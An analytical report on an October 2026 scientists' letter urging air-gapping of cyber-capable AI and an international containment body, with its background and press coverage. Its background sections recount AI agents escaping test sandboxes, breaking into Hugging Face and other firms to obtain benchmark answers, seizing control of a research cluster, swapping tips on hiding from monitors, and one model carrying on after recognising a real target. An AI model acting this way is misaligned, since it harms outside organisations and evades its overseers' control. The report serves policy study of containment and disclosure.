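# How governments and the media received the October 2026 scientists' letter on air-gapping cyber-capable AI

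## AI models that broke out of tests, and the calls that followed, to early October 2026

On 13 October 2026 about 400 scientists, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published "An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community". They wanted AI models that can carry out cyberattacks to be kept off the internet at first. They also wanted an international body to standardise how developers contain such models and to record containment failures. The letter followed a summer in which four large American AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

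A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems; the letter uses the term without defining it. Developers test such models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to stop whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions while limiting what code it can run and what that code can reach. A sandbox may still have openings. OpenAI's, for instance, let models fetch software packages from an internal service. Air-gapping, which means disconnecting a system from the internet, is the strictest form of sandboxing the letter names. A containment failure occurs when a model acts outside the environment its developer assigned to it, whether the model forced a way out or somebody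 had left one open.

Most of the containment failures that became public in 2026 happened during testing. Before releasing a model, developers give it hacking exercises to find out how much damage it could do. In a common format called capture the flag, testers hide a piece of secret information, the flag, on another machine and instruct the model to break in and retrieve it. To measure the model's full abilities, they switch off some of the safeguards in the public version, such as the filters that block hacking requests. Testers are therefore telling the models with the most hacking ability and the fewest restraints to break into something, and containing those models depends heavily on the sandbox they run in.

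### The incidents, in order of disclosure

The first case became public on 16 July, when the victim disclosed it. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. (An agent is a model that acts on a computer by itself over many steps.) The system accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

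Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been running several models through ExploitGym, a set of very hard hacking tasks, to estimate how capable they were. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. When the agents got stuck, they searched for ready-made answers, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to copy them, all without a human telling them to. OpenAI later said that most of the agents already had the flag and that the rest of the break-in did nothing for their scores.

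The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the service that supplied software packages had flaws that OpenAI did not know about. The company was also not running its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company also missed some warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what the messages meant, and the tests resumed.

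The models first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. They first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face caught them within days. OpenAI's staff made the connection with Hugging Face on 20 July. The models also got into four accounts on other online services and took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The Irish Times, reprinting a New York Times article, put the number of actions against Hugging Face at more than 17,000. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in its full account, published on 26 August.

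In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began reviewing its own test records on 23 July. It checked 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations, three in all. It published the result on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incidents dated from April, so some had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic sent notifications on 27 July, and the two organisations it managed to reach at first had not detected anything.

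The tests were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment run by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for AI labs. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines with access, and neither company noticed. In the most serious case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into the real one in four runs, obtaining credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security firm whose infrastructure the model then entered. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, then stopped once its reasoning identified the target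 as real.

Anthropic regards all this as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the fit between what a model does and what its developers intend. That seems right for the open connection but is harder to accept for Opus 4.7. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5 went to lengths that "fall short of ideal behavior". It considers it hopeful that the research model stopped, but warns that three incidents are not an experiment.

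Meta told the public much less. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company; the broadcaster WDBO dated the statement to 6 August. Fortune (2026) credited the technology news site The Information with the first report, which Meta then confirmed. Irregular was again running a cybersecurity test, and a misconfiguration had again given the model access to the internet. The model then exploited a weakness in an outside company's service. Meta did not name the company and promised a report after its investigation. NPR's *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) described the statement as very brief and vague. It remained unclear how long the intrusion had gone unnoticed. Irregular later said that it had notified all the relevant labs in late July,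 which would mean that Meta knew about a week before the public did.

In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a nearly abandoned German wiki and had used its pages to swap tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. According to a reconstruction by the programmer Willison, the first posts appeared on 24 May, a human moderator began removing them on 2 June, and the activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a flurry in early July. The activity overlapped with the run-up to the Hugging Face break-in, and the moderator had seen signs of it weeks before OpenAI's alarm went off.

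On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases and introduced a new internal process for reporting such incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) lists hidden errors, misused credentials and files moved online, all by unreleased models during training or testing. Not all of these are strictly containment failures, because a model that conceals a mistake may never have left its sandbox.

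Google was the last of the four to confirm a breakout. On 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, it confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during a capture-the-flag exercise that Irregular was running to test the model's hacking ability. As in Anthropic's worst case, the fictional target had the name of a real company, and the model had internet access by mistake. Gemini used basic techniques. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said that the model had stopped each time it became clear that the company was real, and that Google had made sure all three companies knew, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Irregular notified the labs in late July, which suggests that the intrusions had gone unnoticed for about two months.

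The public did not hear for almost two more months. Willison (2026) pointed out that Google had known in July and had kept the matter to itself until the newspaper got in touch. Google said the hacks did not warrant disclosure because the model had done the companies no harm and had ended each intrusion at once. That may well be true of these three cases, but Google's approach left the company whose model had done the hacking to judge what counted as harm, and no outside body kept a mandatory list of such cases.

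The failures at the four companies were not entirely independent of one another. All four had incidents linked to Irregular, The Straits Times reported, although the Hugging Face break-in came from OpenAI's own internal testing. Irregular told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that the same security issues were behind Google's case and the similar ones at the other labs. A source familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each had a different understanding of how the tests would run. Only OpenAI's models are known to have defeated a working barrier. Because every one of these intrusions needed an internet connection, an air gap is relevant both when a model defeats a barrier and when no working barrier exists, but it gives no protection if someone forgets to put it in place.

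The last case to surface before the letter is also the least certain. On 30 September Transluce, a San Francisco lab that monitors AI activity, reported that an AI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) describes 899 search queries on 28 May and 9 June, all about divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and says 13 of them probed for weaknesses in the search function. No one has shown that the attempt came out of a test, and Transluce did not confidently attribute it to OpenAI's agents, though it found the tactics consistent with activity it had attributed to them in the same period.

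Transluce informed the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it had no indication that any government system had been compromised. OpenAI told Reuters that it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing (*AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says*, 2026). The attempted hacking was minor, because the records were a century old and the public could already look them up. But it made a national government one of the targets, and Canada had been promoting an international AI safety organisation since September.

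### What others had already asked for

By October several groups had published demands of their own. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure and two days before Anthropic's. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

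The worry behind that phrase is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors and each generation builds the next faster than people can follow. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so the signatories wanted a way to slow everyone at once and check that they had complied. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause.

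The employees' statement, like the October letter, says the work has to be international. But it concerns the speed of research, and does not cover how a company should confine a model it has already built or whom it should tell when the model gets out. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, connected the two subjects in its newsletter *AISN #78*. It argued that computer security will probably need years of work before it can contain such models reliably, while the models improve much faster, so more escapes are likely unless development slows. That argument puts pacing first, whereas the October signatories asked developers to disconnect the models, which they could do at once.

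After the Hugging Face incident, a coalition of AI policy, safety and research leaders made a narrower request to the Trump administration. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* lists the signatories. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led the coalition. The other signatories were Sid Hiregowdara of CivAI, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, David Kasten of Palisade Research, Ross Gruetzemacher of the Transformative Futures Institute, Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, Vael Gates of Humans in Control, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, Samuel Hammond, Ruby Scanlon and Nate Soares.

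They wanted an independent investigation, with outside auditors, into how the breach happened, whether OpenAI's safeguards and reporting were adequate, and how to prevent another breach. They also wanted the White House to use the findings to add clear rules for assessing the risks of advanced AI to its executive order of 2 June.

The outside review that did take place shows why the coalition cared about independence. OpenAI had brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI had set the dates under review, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's investigation and planned remedies. Wildeford compared this to an aircraft manufacturer limiting the inquiry into a crash. Fortune (2026), which reported the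 comparison, argued for a regulator with the power to investigate and to compel companies to hand over evidence. The coalition had requested an inquiry by one government into one event, whereas the October letter proposed a standing international body to record containment failures wherever they happened, and containment standards that would apply before the next failure.

One politician, Senator Blunt Rochester, came closer to the scientists' position on containment. In a letter of 7 August about the Meta case, the senator called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for the testing of the most advanced ("frontier") models, and rejected "misconfigurations" as an excuse when the stakes were this high (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). The containment and disclosure rules would do within the United States much of what the October signatories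 wanted done internationally, but they would not bind developers in other countries.

On 27 August, the day after OpenAI's full report, more than 100 companies published an open letter on cyber defence. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the security firm CrowdStrike, and the card companies Visa and Mastercard. They predicted that attacks using AI would become far more common and more sophisticated, and said defenders had limited time to prepare. Google's own incident was not yet public, though by Willison's account the company had known about it since July.

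The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* reports what the companies asked of each group. All organisations should treat cyber defence as an urgent matter for their leaders and fix the weaknesses in their own software. Security companies should help others withstand AI-enabled attacks, and governments should coordinate information sharing with industry. The leading AI labs should give defenders of critical infrastructure AI access, funding and training. The Irish Times adds that the companies wanted governments to help pay for cyber defence, and that hospitals were among the organisations to receive the best models.

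Nearly all of this concerns the targets of attacks. None of the demands the two newspapers reported deals with how AI labs confine their own models, although three of the signatories had had a containment failure within the previous five months. The companies also do not appear to have asked for common containment standards or a public record of failures. Their main remedy, wider access to strong models, conflicts somewhat with air-gapping, because a hospital's security staff cannot easily use a model that its developer keeps offline. A developer could keep a model offline during testing and then give it to defenders, but the August demands begin with the second step.

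## What the letter of 13 October asked for and who signed it

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) has two paragraphs of argument and three recommendations, about 400 words in all, followed by the signatories' names. It names no company, government or particular incident. It describes the whole summer in one sentence, as a series of security failures in which AI models "bypassed insufficiently sandboxed environments" and compromised other organisations' systems. That description fits the Hugging Face break-in better than the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, in which the models had little to bypass.

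### Two explanations of the incidents

The signatories say these failures can be seen as evidence for the importance of alignment, because the models did not behave predictably, or as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which stronger sandboxes and procedures would have prevented. They want both better alignment and stronger sandboxes, and they warn that without immediate changes such incidents will continue and will do far more damage to critical infrastructure.

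There is a good case for using both sandboxing and alignment, since each can partly make up for a failure of the other. A sandbox limits what a model can reach, and alignment affects what the model does with whatever it can reach. Anthropic's research model stopped once it recognised a real target, but Claude Opus 4.7 carried on, and only a closed connection would have protected the company it entered.

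The letter's timetable does not give the two explanations equal weight, however. Everything the signatories want done at once is a containment measure, because a company can disconnect a machine today but cannot produce a well-aligned model by next week. The signatories also write of "our currently limited ability to predict" whether a model's actions will cause a security failure. They propose more research on alignment and, later, international standards for it. Someone who blamed the incidents entirely on bad engineering could accept the immediate demands without accepting anything about alignment.

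Before their recommendations, the signatories state a general principle for all internet-connected AI models, whether or not they are cyber-capable. What a containment system allows a model to do should depend on how well people can predict that the model will do no harm. Under that principle, a developer might let a poorly understood model read a few approved websites but not send data to them or run code on outside machines. The signatories call this balance a significant challenge and give no formula for it. They want a record of failures because they expect to get the balance wrong sometimes.

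### The three recommendations

The letter calls on organisations that develop, deploy or test cyber-capable models to "immediately adopt high-assurance containment systems" and "initially default to airgapping" the models. In computer security, high assurance means that builders can give strong evidence that a system works as intended, for example from extensive testing or mathematical proof. Because the signatories include testers, the demand for containment also covers outside firms such as Irregular, which was involved in incidents at all four companies.

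The signatories thus propose air-gapping as an initial default that allows exceptions and would eventually end, but they do not make clear when. "Initially" could refer to the early life of each model, so that every new cyber-capable model would start offline and go online after further checks, or to the present period, before better methods of containment are ready. Earlier in the letter they recommend air-gapping "in the short term", which suggests the present period, but they may well have meant both. They set no test that a model must pass before it goes online and name nobody to approve exceptions, so in practice the company that built the model would decide.

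They also define air-gapping only in passing, as "disconnecting from the internet". The OpenAI case shows that this is not precise enough, because the models got out through the internal service that supplied software packages. A strict air gap would rule out any such route, so the testers would have to copy the packages onto the closed network beforehand. A company could have said in good faith that it was already complying if it took "disconnecting" to mean only that its models had no direct internet connection.

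A strict air gap is inconvenient but feasible for testing. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers can put the model, the target machine and the flag on one closed network. If the fictional target shares its name with a real company, no harm results because the model cannot reach the company.

Deployment is harder to air-gap because most customers use commercial models over the internet. A complete air gap would mean taking a model off the market or running it only on isolated machines. The signatories may have meant a milder restriction, under which customers could still send requests to a model but the model could not contact anything else. The difference is very large for a company with a model on sale, but the signatories include deployment in their recommendation without explaining which they mean.

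The signatories are less definite about who should create the international containment body they propose. They call to "establish an international body" in consultation with governments and a wide range of AI and cybersecurity experts, but they do not say who should do this or by when.

The body's main job would be to standardise best practices, "for the public good", for methods of alignment and containment that, "unlike airgapping, allow for greater access outside the sandbox". The letter's example of such access is an internet connection. The body would therefore work mostly on how to let models go online safely, and air-gapping would be a stopgap until it had some answers. This plan is more permissive than a call to cut AI off from the internet, and more realistic, since much of what customers want from an AI agent, such as looking things up or maintaining a website, requires a connection.

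The signatories do not say which methods they have in mind. Plausible candidates include lists of approved sites, human approval for risky actions, and monitoring that stops a model when its written reasoning or actions look suspicious. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have given early warning of the Hugging Face breach, which is some reason to think such methods can help. But the company made that estimate itself, after the event, and a standard would need tests that outsiders could repeat.

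Standards for containment, such as rules on network access, will probably come sooner than standards for alignment. An inspector can check whether a sandboxed machine can contact an outside address. It is much harder to show that a model will behave well in situations its developers have not tried, as the signatories concede in their remark about prediction.

The body would set standards for methods other than air-gapping, while the organisations would be responsible for their own air gaps. Yet in the exercises that Irregular ran for Anthropic and Google, the models were supposed to be offline and were not. A shared checklist or an outside inspection could catch that mistake quite cheaply. The term "high-assurance" suggests that the signatories want more than a company's belief that it has closed the connection, but the signatories do not ask for anyone else to check.

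The body's other job would be to record and track containment failures. Under the last recommendation, security incidents involving containment failure "must" go to the body and "eventually" become public. The signatories want this because researchers need to learn from mistakes and the public needs to be able to hold organisations to account. Their wording is stronger here than for containment systems, which organisations "should" adopt.

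The order matters because the public might not hear at once. The signatories do not explain the delay, but security researchers usually report a software flaw to its maker first and publish after the maker has had time to fix it, so that attackers cannot use the report as instructions. The same reasoning would apply to a report on how a model got out of a sandbox that other companies also use. Without a deadline, though, "eventually" could mean a week or several years. Other developers can learn from a confidential report if the body passes on the lesson, but accountability depends on publication.

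Such a rule would have affected Google more than Anthropic. Anthropic soon published its findings, whereas Google kept its three intrusions quiet on the grounds that they had done no harm. The signatories make no exception for harmless intrusions, so Google would have had to report all three to the body, although it could still have argued for a long wait before publication.

A reporting rule also covers only the failures that somebody notices. Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old test records, and the signatories do not ask organisations to keep or search such records. A company that monitored its models poorly would have less to report than a careful one, so few entries in the register could be a sign of poor monitoring.

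### What the letter leaves open

The letter's most awkward omission is a definition of "cyber-capable". The signatories want organisations to act immediately, so organisations need to know which of their models are affected. A high threshold, such as the ability to find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, would cover only the strongest models. It might miss others that can already do damage, since Gemini got into three companies with basic techniques. A low threshold would cover a large share of general-purpose models, because a model that writes software well can usually find some weaknesses in it. Developers could reasonably disagree about where to set the threshold, and each has a commercial interest in setting it high.

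The signatories do not explain who would compel a company to report, either. The letter does not mention legislation, inspections or penalties. An international body could require reports if governments gave it that power by treaty, or if each government passed its own law obliging companies to report to it. Companies could also agree to report voluntarily, but then a company that preferred not to report could refuse, despite the letter's "must". Until the body exists, nobody would receive the reports, because the signatories do not suggest a national agency or existing organisation to collect them.

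The letter also leaves open how the body would be set up and who would pay for it. If AI companies funded it, the body would depend on the organisations whose failures it recorded. Government funding would avoid that, but the governments would have to agree on membership and on who could see reports that might contain details useful for an attack. This omission is easier to excuse, because the signatories ask for consultation first and a 400-word letter has little room to design an institution.

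For models already in public use, the signatories do not say whether the developer should take them offline, restrict what they can do or leave them alone. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, cannot disconnect the copies that other people hold. The recommendation also covers deployers, so it could still apply to the organisations that run those copies, but there may be thousands of them and many would be hard to identify.

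The letter also includes no duty to tell the organisation whose systems a model has entered. The signatories want reports to go to the international body and then to the public. A company that has not detected the intrusion itself, like those Anthropic first contacted, needs prompt notice more than a public register, because it may have to change its passwords or work out what data the model took.

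### The drafters and signatories

David Lie, a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, helped draft the letter and signed it. In Nichols' *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), Lie says the drafters were concerned about models "breaking containment during testing". They wrote the letter after talking with people in both the AI and security communities, in the hope of improving the situation. Nichols does not name the other drafters.

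Lie's account helps explain why the letter starts with two explanations of the summer's incidents. AI safety researchers would tend to blame an alignment problem and security researchers a badly built sandbox, so a letter that picked one might have lost signatures from the other group. His account may also explain why the demands are so limited. Nichols points out that Hinton and Bengio have both signed many earlier letters about the potentially devastating effects of AI. This one doesn't mention human extinction or ask developers to stop building stronger models, so a security researcher with no firm opinion on either subject could sign it.

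The letter's page lists 420 signatories. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reported around 400, from 34 countries, and other reports put the number at 406. The counts may differ because more people signed after the first reporters saw the list.

dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026) described the signatories as more than 400 scientists who pioneered artificial intelligence. The description fits Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and Bengio. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun, who did not sign. The list also includes well-known AI researchers such as Yejin Choi and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia and Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University.

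But many of the signatories are known for their work in computer security, including the cryptographer Dan Boneh of Stanford, Lorrie Cranor of Carnegie Mellon University, David Basin of ETH Zurich, Herbert Bos of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam and Srini Devadas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ron Deibert, whose Citizen Lab in Toronto investigates spyware and digital surveillance, also signed. A few, such as Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, work on both AI and security, studying how attackers can fool machine-learning systems. Signatories from other fields include the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik, the philosopher David Danks and the legal scholar Paul De Hert.

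The security researchers give the letter an authority that Hinton and Bengio alone could not, because whether a sandbox is good enough is a question about computer security. Some of them have spent their careers breaking into systems that the makers thought were closed. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the demand as the work of AI researchers who know little about security. It does not show that air-gapping is practical for a company that sells its models online, since that depends on costs that academics do not bear.

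The signatories are also much more independent of the AI industry than the people behind the summer's other appeals. The first hundred in the alphabetical list all have the title of professor or doctor, and none lists an AI company as an affiliation. They work in 25 countries, with about a third in the United States. By contrast, "Pacing the Frontier" came from employees of the AI companies, and the signatories of OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the appeal of 27 August, were nearly all businesses, including Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. A drawback of this independence is that few of the academics can have seen from the inside how the companies run their tests.

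At least one signatory, Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University, works in China. His signature does not represent the Chinese government, but it means the proposal has some support in China, which would need to take part in an international body for that body's standards to cover the leading developers.

An unusually large share of the signatories are Canadian. Nichols counted nearly 70, about one in six. The figure may include people who work abroad. The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026) lists Gillian Hadfield among the Canadian signatories, although she is a professor at Johns Hopkins University in the United States.

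Hadfield is also one of several signatories with a role close to government. Shortly before the letter came out, Prime Minister Mark Carney named her to his new AI advisory council. Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis, who also signed, lead the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body. The Canadian Press does not suggest that any of them signed on the government's behalf, but they could make the letter's case directly to the federal government, which was already promoting an international organisation of its own.

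## How the news agencies reported the letter in the first days

Many of the newspapers and websites that covered the letter used articles bought from news agencies, so their readers knew it only through an agency's headline and paraphrase. Reuters and The Canadian Press reported the letter on 13 October, the day it was published, and dpa-AFX, a German financial news agency, followed by 15 October. Each led with a different part of the letter. Reuters chose the international body, The Canadian Press the risk of worse incidents and the Canadians among the signatories, and dpa-AFX the disconnection of models from the internet.

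The agencies probably had the text in advance. The Winnipeg Free Press posted The Canadian Press's report a few seconds after 5 a.m. local time, or 6 a.m. in Ottawa. Publishing a finished article on the hour suggests an embargo, an agreement with journalists not to publish before a set time. The organisers were also ready for questions from the press. The letter's page lists media contacts, and David Lie, who helped draft the letter, gave a telephone interview to Alex Riehl of BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, for an article that appeared the same day. Reporters could have asked what vague passages meant, but neither Reuters nor The Canadian Press quoted a signatory.

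### What each agency chose as the news

The Canadian Press emphasised the danger in its headline, "More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made, scientists warn". The Ottawa reporter Anja Karadeglija opened with the "dozens of Canadian academics" in an international group that wanted better containment. She did not give the total number of signatories. She quoted the letter at length three times, on the summer's security failures, the greater damage to come and air-gapping, and quoted nobody else.

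The rest of her article is background, mostly for Canadian readers. She names several Canadian signatories and summarizes the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which she says helped fuel "widespread public alarm". She also mentions the failed attempt to hack Library and Archives Canada. The article ends with a remark by Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, about an international "technology stability board". Solomon made the remark in September, so it was not a direct response to the letter, though its placement could give that impression.

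Karadeglija's background contains one error. She writes that Meta's model "accessed the internet on its own", but a misconfiguration had given it access. The difference matters for a letter about containment because a mistake by the testers and an escape by a model need different remedies.

Some outlets changed the emphasis of the Canadian report without changing its text. BNN Bloomberg ran The Canadian Press story with a video whose caption begins with warnings that "AI will kill us all", a subject the letter avoids. The Saskatoon radio station CKOM summarized the Canadian Press report with the Library and Archives case, which the letter does not mention. The Quebec site EnBeauce ran the headline *D'autres incidents de piratage liés à l'IA sont à prévoir* (2026), announcing that researchers expected more AI hacking incidents. It looks like a shortened translation of the Canadian Press headline,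 but it leaves out "more damaging" and "unless changes are made", which turns a conditional warning into a forecast.

Reuters treated the letter as a proposal about governance. Its reporter wrote in the first sentence that the scientists wanted "an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting" for advanced AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The second sentence described the body's standards and its registry of incidents. Isolation from outside networks, one of the measures the signatories wanted immediately, did not appear until the third. The story did not quote the letter directly.

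Reuters also gave the most political context. It reported that a month earlier Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which had no formal means of enforcement. These six companies included all four that had admitted to containment failures. Reuters added that the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considered the bloc's AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, and that the Trump administration had stopped blocking US labs from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models. Virkkunen spoke on 9 October and the US decision came on 11 October, so neither was a direct answer to the letter.

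In this context, the letter can fairly be read as an intervention in a dispute over whether AI companies can supervise themselves, although the signatories did not mention the accord, the AI Act or any government's policy.

The only critic in the Reuters report is Yann LeCun, who had attributed the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. His view, as Reuters reported it, is compatible with much of the letter. The signatories accepted that the incidents could be seen as a lapse in ordinary security practice, and they made no claim about existential risk. LeCun may have had other reasons for not signing.

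dpa-AFX chose the most concrete demand. Its headline, "AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet Until They Are Proven Safe", is also the most dramatic of the three. The article, datelined Washington, opens with the scientists' call for air-gapping "advanced cyber-capable AI models". An agency that writes for investors had good reason to start there, since disconnection could affect what AI companies are able to sell, while the international body was still only an idea.

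The headline of Agence France-Presse's *IA* (2026), published on 13 October, has researchers demanding "immediate changes" to prevent major incidents. Like The Canadian Press, the French agency featured the danger in its headline, but it put the demand before the warning. A day later, the headline of Europa Press' *Más de 400 científicos de todo el mundo piden medidas más robustas* (2026) reported a request by more than 400 scientists for stronger containment measures. This is the least striking of the five headlines and probably the best short summary, because the recommendations all aim for better containment, though it omits the restriction to cyber-capable models.

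Agence France-Presse counted 225 researchers, little more than half the 420 on the letter's page. The agency may have used an early list circulated before publication, which would fit with an embargo, but Reuters reported around 400 on the same day. Morocco's Le Matin repeated the lower figure on 14 October in *IA : 225 chercheurs réclament des changements immédiats pour prévenir des incidents majeurs* (2026).

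### The agencies' claims and the letter's text

The table compares the three agencies' main claims with the wording of *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community*.

| Agency | Claim | The letter's text | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters (headline) | The body would "enforce" safety standards | The body "standardizes" best practices | No |
| Reuters | Models should be subject to "independent oversight" | No such demand | No |
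| Reuters | Voluntary industry commitments are not enough | No mention of such commitments, but incident reports "must" go to the body | Not stated |
| Reuters | The registry would hold "significant" security incidents | Covers security incidents "involving containment failure", with no threshold | Too narrow |
| The Canadian Press | Without changes, more damaging incidents will follow | The same warning, with "immediate" before "changes" | Yes |
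| The Canadian Press | An international body should standardise best practices | The same, plus a record of failures | Incomplete |
| dpa-AFX | Scientists want cyber-capable models air-gapped | Organisations should "initially default to airgapping" them | Yes |
| dpa-AFX (headline) | AI models should stay offline until "proven safe" | Applies to cyber-capable models and sets no test for going online | No |

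The two claims about oversight and voluntary commitments are the hardest to explain. Reuters attributes both to the letter itself and mentions no interview or press release. The passages that The Canadian Press quoted early that morning match the published text word for word, so the signatories probably did not change the wording after Reuters saw it, though those passages cover only part of the letter.

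The reporter may have drawn on material that the organisers sent to journalists with the advance text, or on a conversation that the report did not quote. The reporter may also have inferred the conclusion from the letter's demands. People who want an outside body to record failures, and who say that companies "must" report to it, presumably do not trust companies to report everything voluntarily. The sentence about voluntary commitments comes just before the one about the White House accord, so it also introduces the political context. That makes an inference somewhat more likely than an unquoted interview, but the origin of both claims remains unknown.

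These claims change the proposal, even if many signatories would agree with them. In the letter, each organisation is responsible for its own air gap, and nobody else has to check it. "Independent oversight" would mean that an outsider had some right to inspect the sandbox or to refuse a model access to the internet. A reader of the Reuters report would therefore think the scientists had dealt with the lack of outside checks, a weakness the letter leaves open.

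Reuters went further by writing that organisations should tighten containment "while governments work towards a more formal oversight regime". The signatories mention governments only once, as parties to consult about the international body. They may well expect governments to set up the body, but they describe no regime and give governments no task beyond the consultation.

The word "enforce" appears in the headline of the Reuters story on the Bangladeshi site bdnews24, but the reporter never uses it of the proposed body and writes "oversee" instead. Either Reuters or the site's own editors could have written the headline. In a Greek article from the same hour, *400 επιστήμονες του κλάδου ζητούν εποπτικό φορέα για τον έλεγχο της AI*, Τσαϊλάρη (2026) summarised the proposal for HuffPost Greece in terms very close to those of Reuters, including the industry-wide standards and the list of serious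 incidents. Its headline calls for a supervisory body, which matches "oversee" rather than "enforce". This suggests that the stronger word did not accompany every copy of the story, although a translator could also have softened it.

A body that enforces standards needs legal powers, whereas one that only standardises practices can start work with experts and a modest budget. Riehl made a similar mistake by calling the body an "international AI regulator". Both descriptions make the proposal sound more powerful than it is. They also make it sound harder to achieve, because governments are much less willing to give up regulatory authority than to agree to a common handbook.

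Other changes in the Reuters report weakened the proposal. Reuters limits the registry to "significant" security incidents, which would have let Google argue that its three intrusions did not qualify. It also refers to organisations "developing or testing" cyber-capable models but omits those deploying them. Air-gapping would burden companies most in deployment, so the omission makes the recommendation look like a rule for laboratories.

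Reuters wrote that models bypassed their testing environments "in some cases", which is more accurate than the letter's sweeping description of the summer's events.

The Canadian Press made fewer mistakes than Reuters, largely because Karadeglija quoted the letter more and paraphrased it less. But her report is incomplete. All three of her long quotations come from the letter's two paragraphs of argument, not the recommendations that follow. She gives the international body one sentence, about best practices, and does not mention its record of containment failures or the duty to report them. A Canadian reader would have learned that scientists expected worse incidents and wanted better sandboxes, but not that they wanted companies to disclose their failures. This is a large omission, because the article lists four companies' disclosures, some of them months late.

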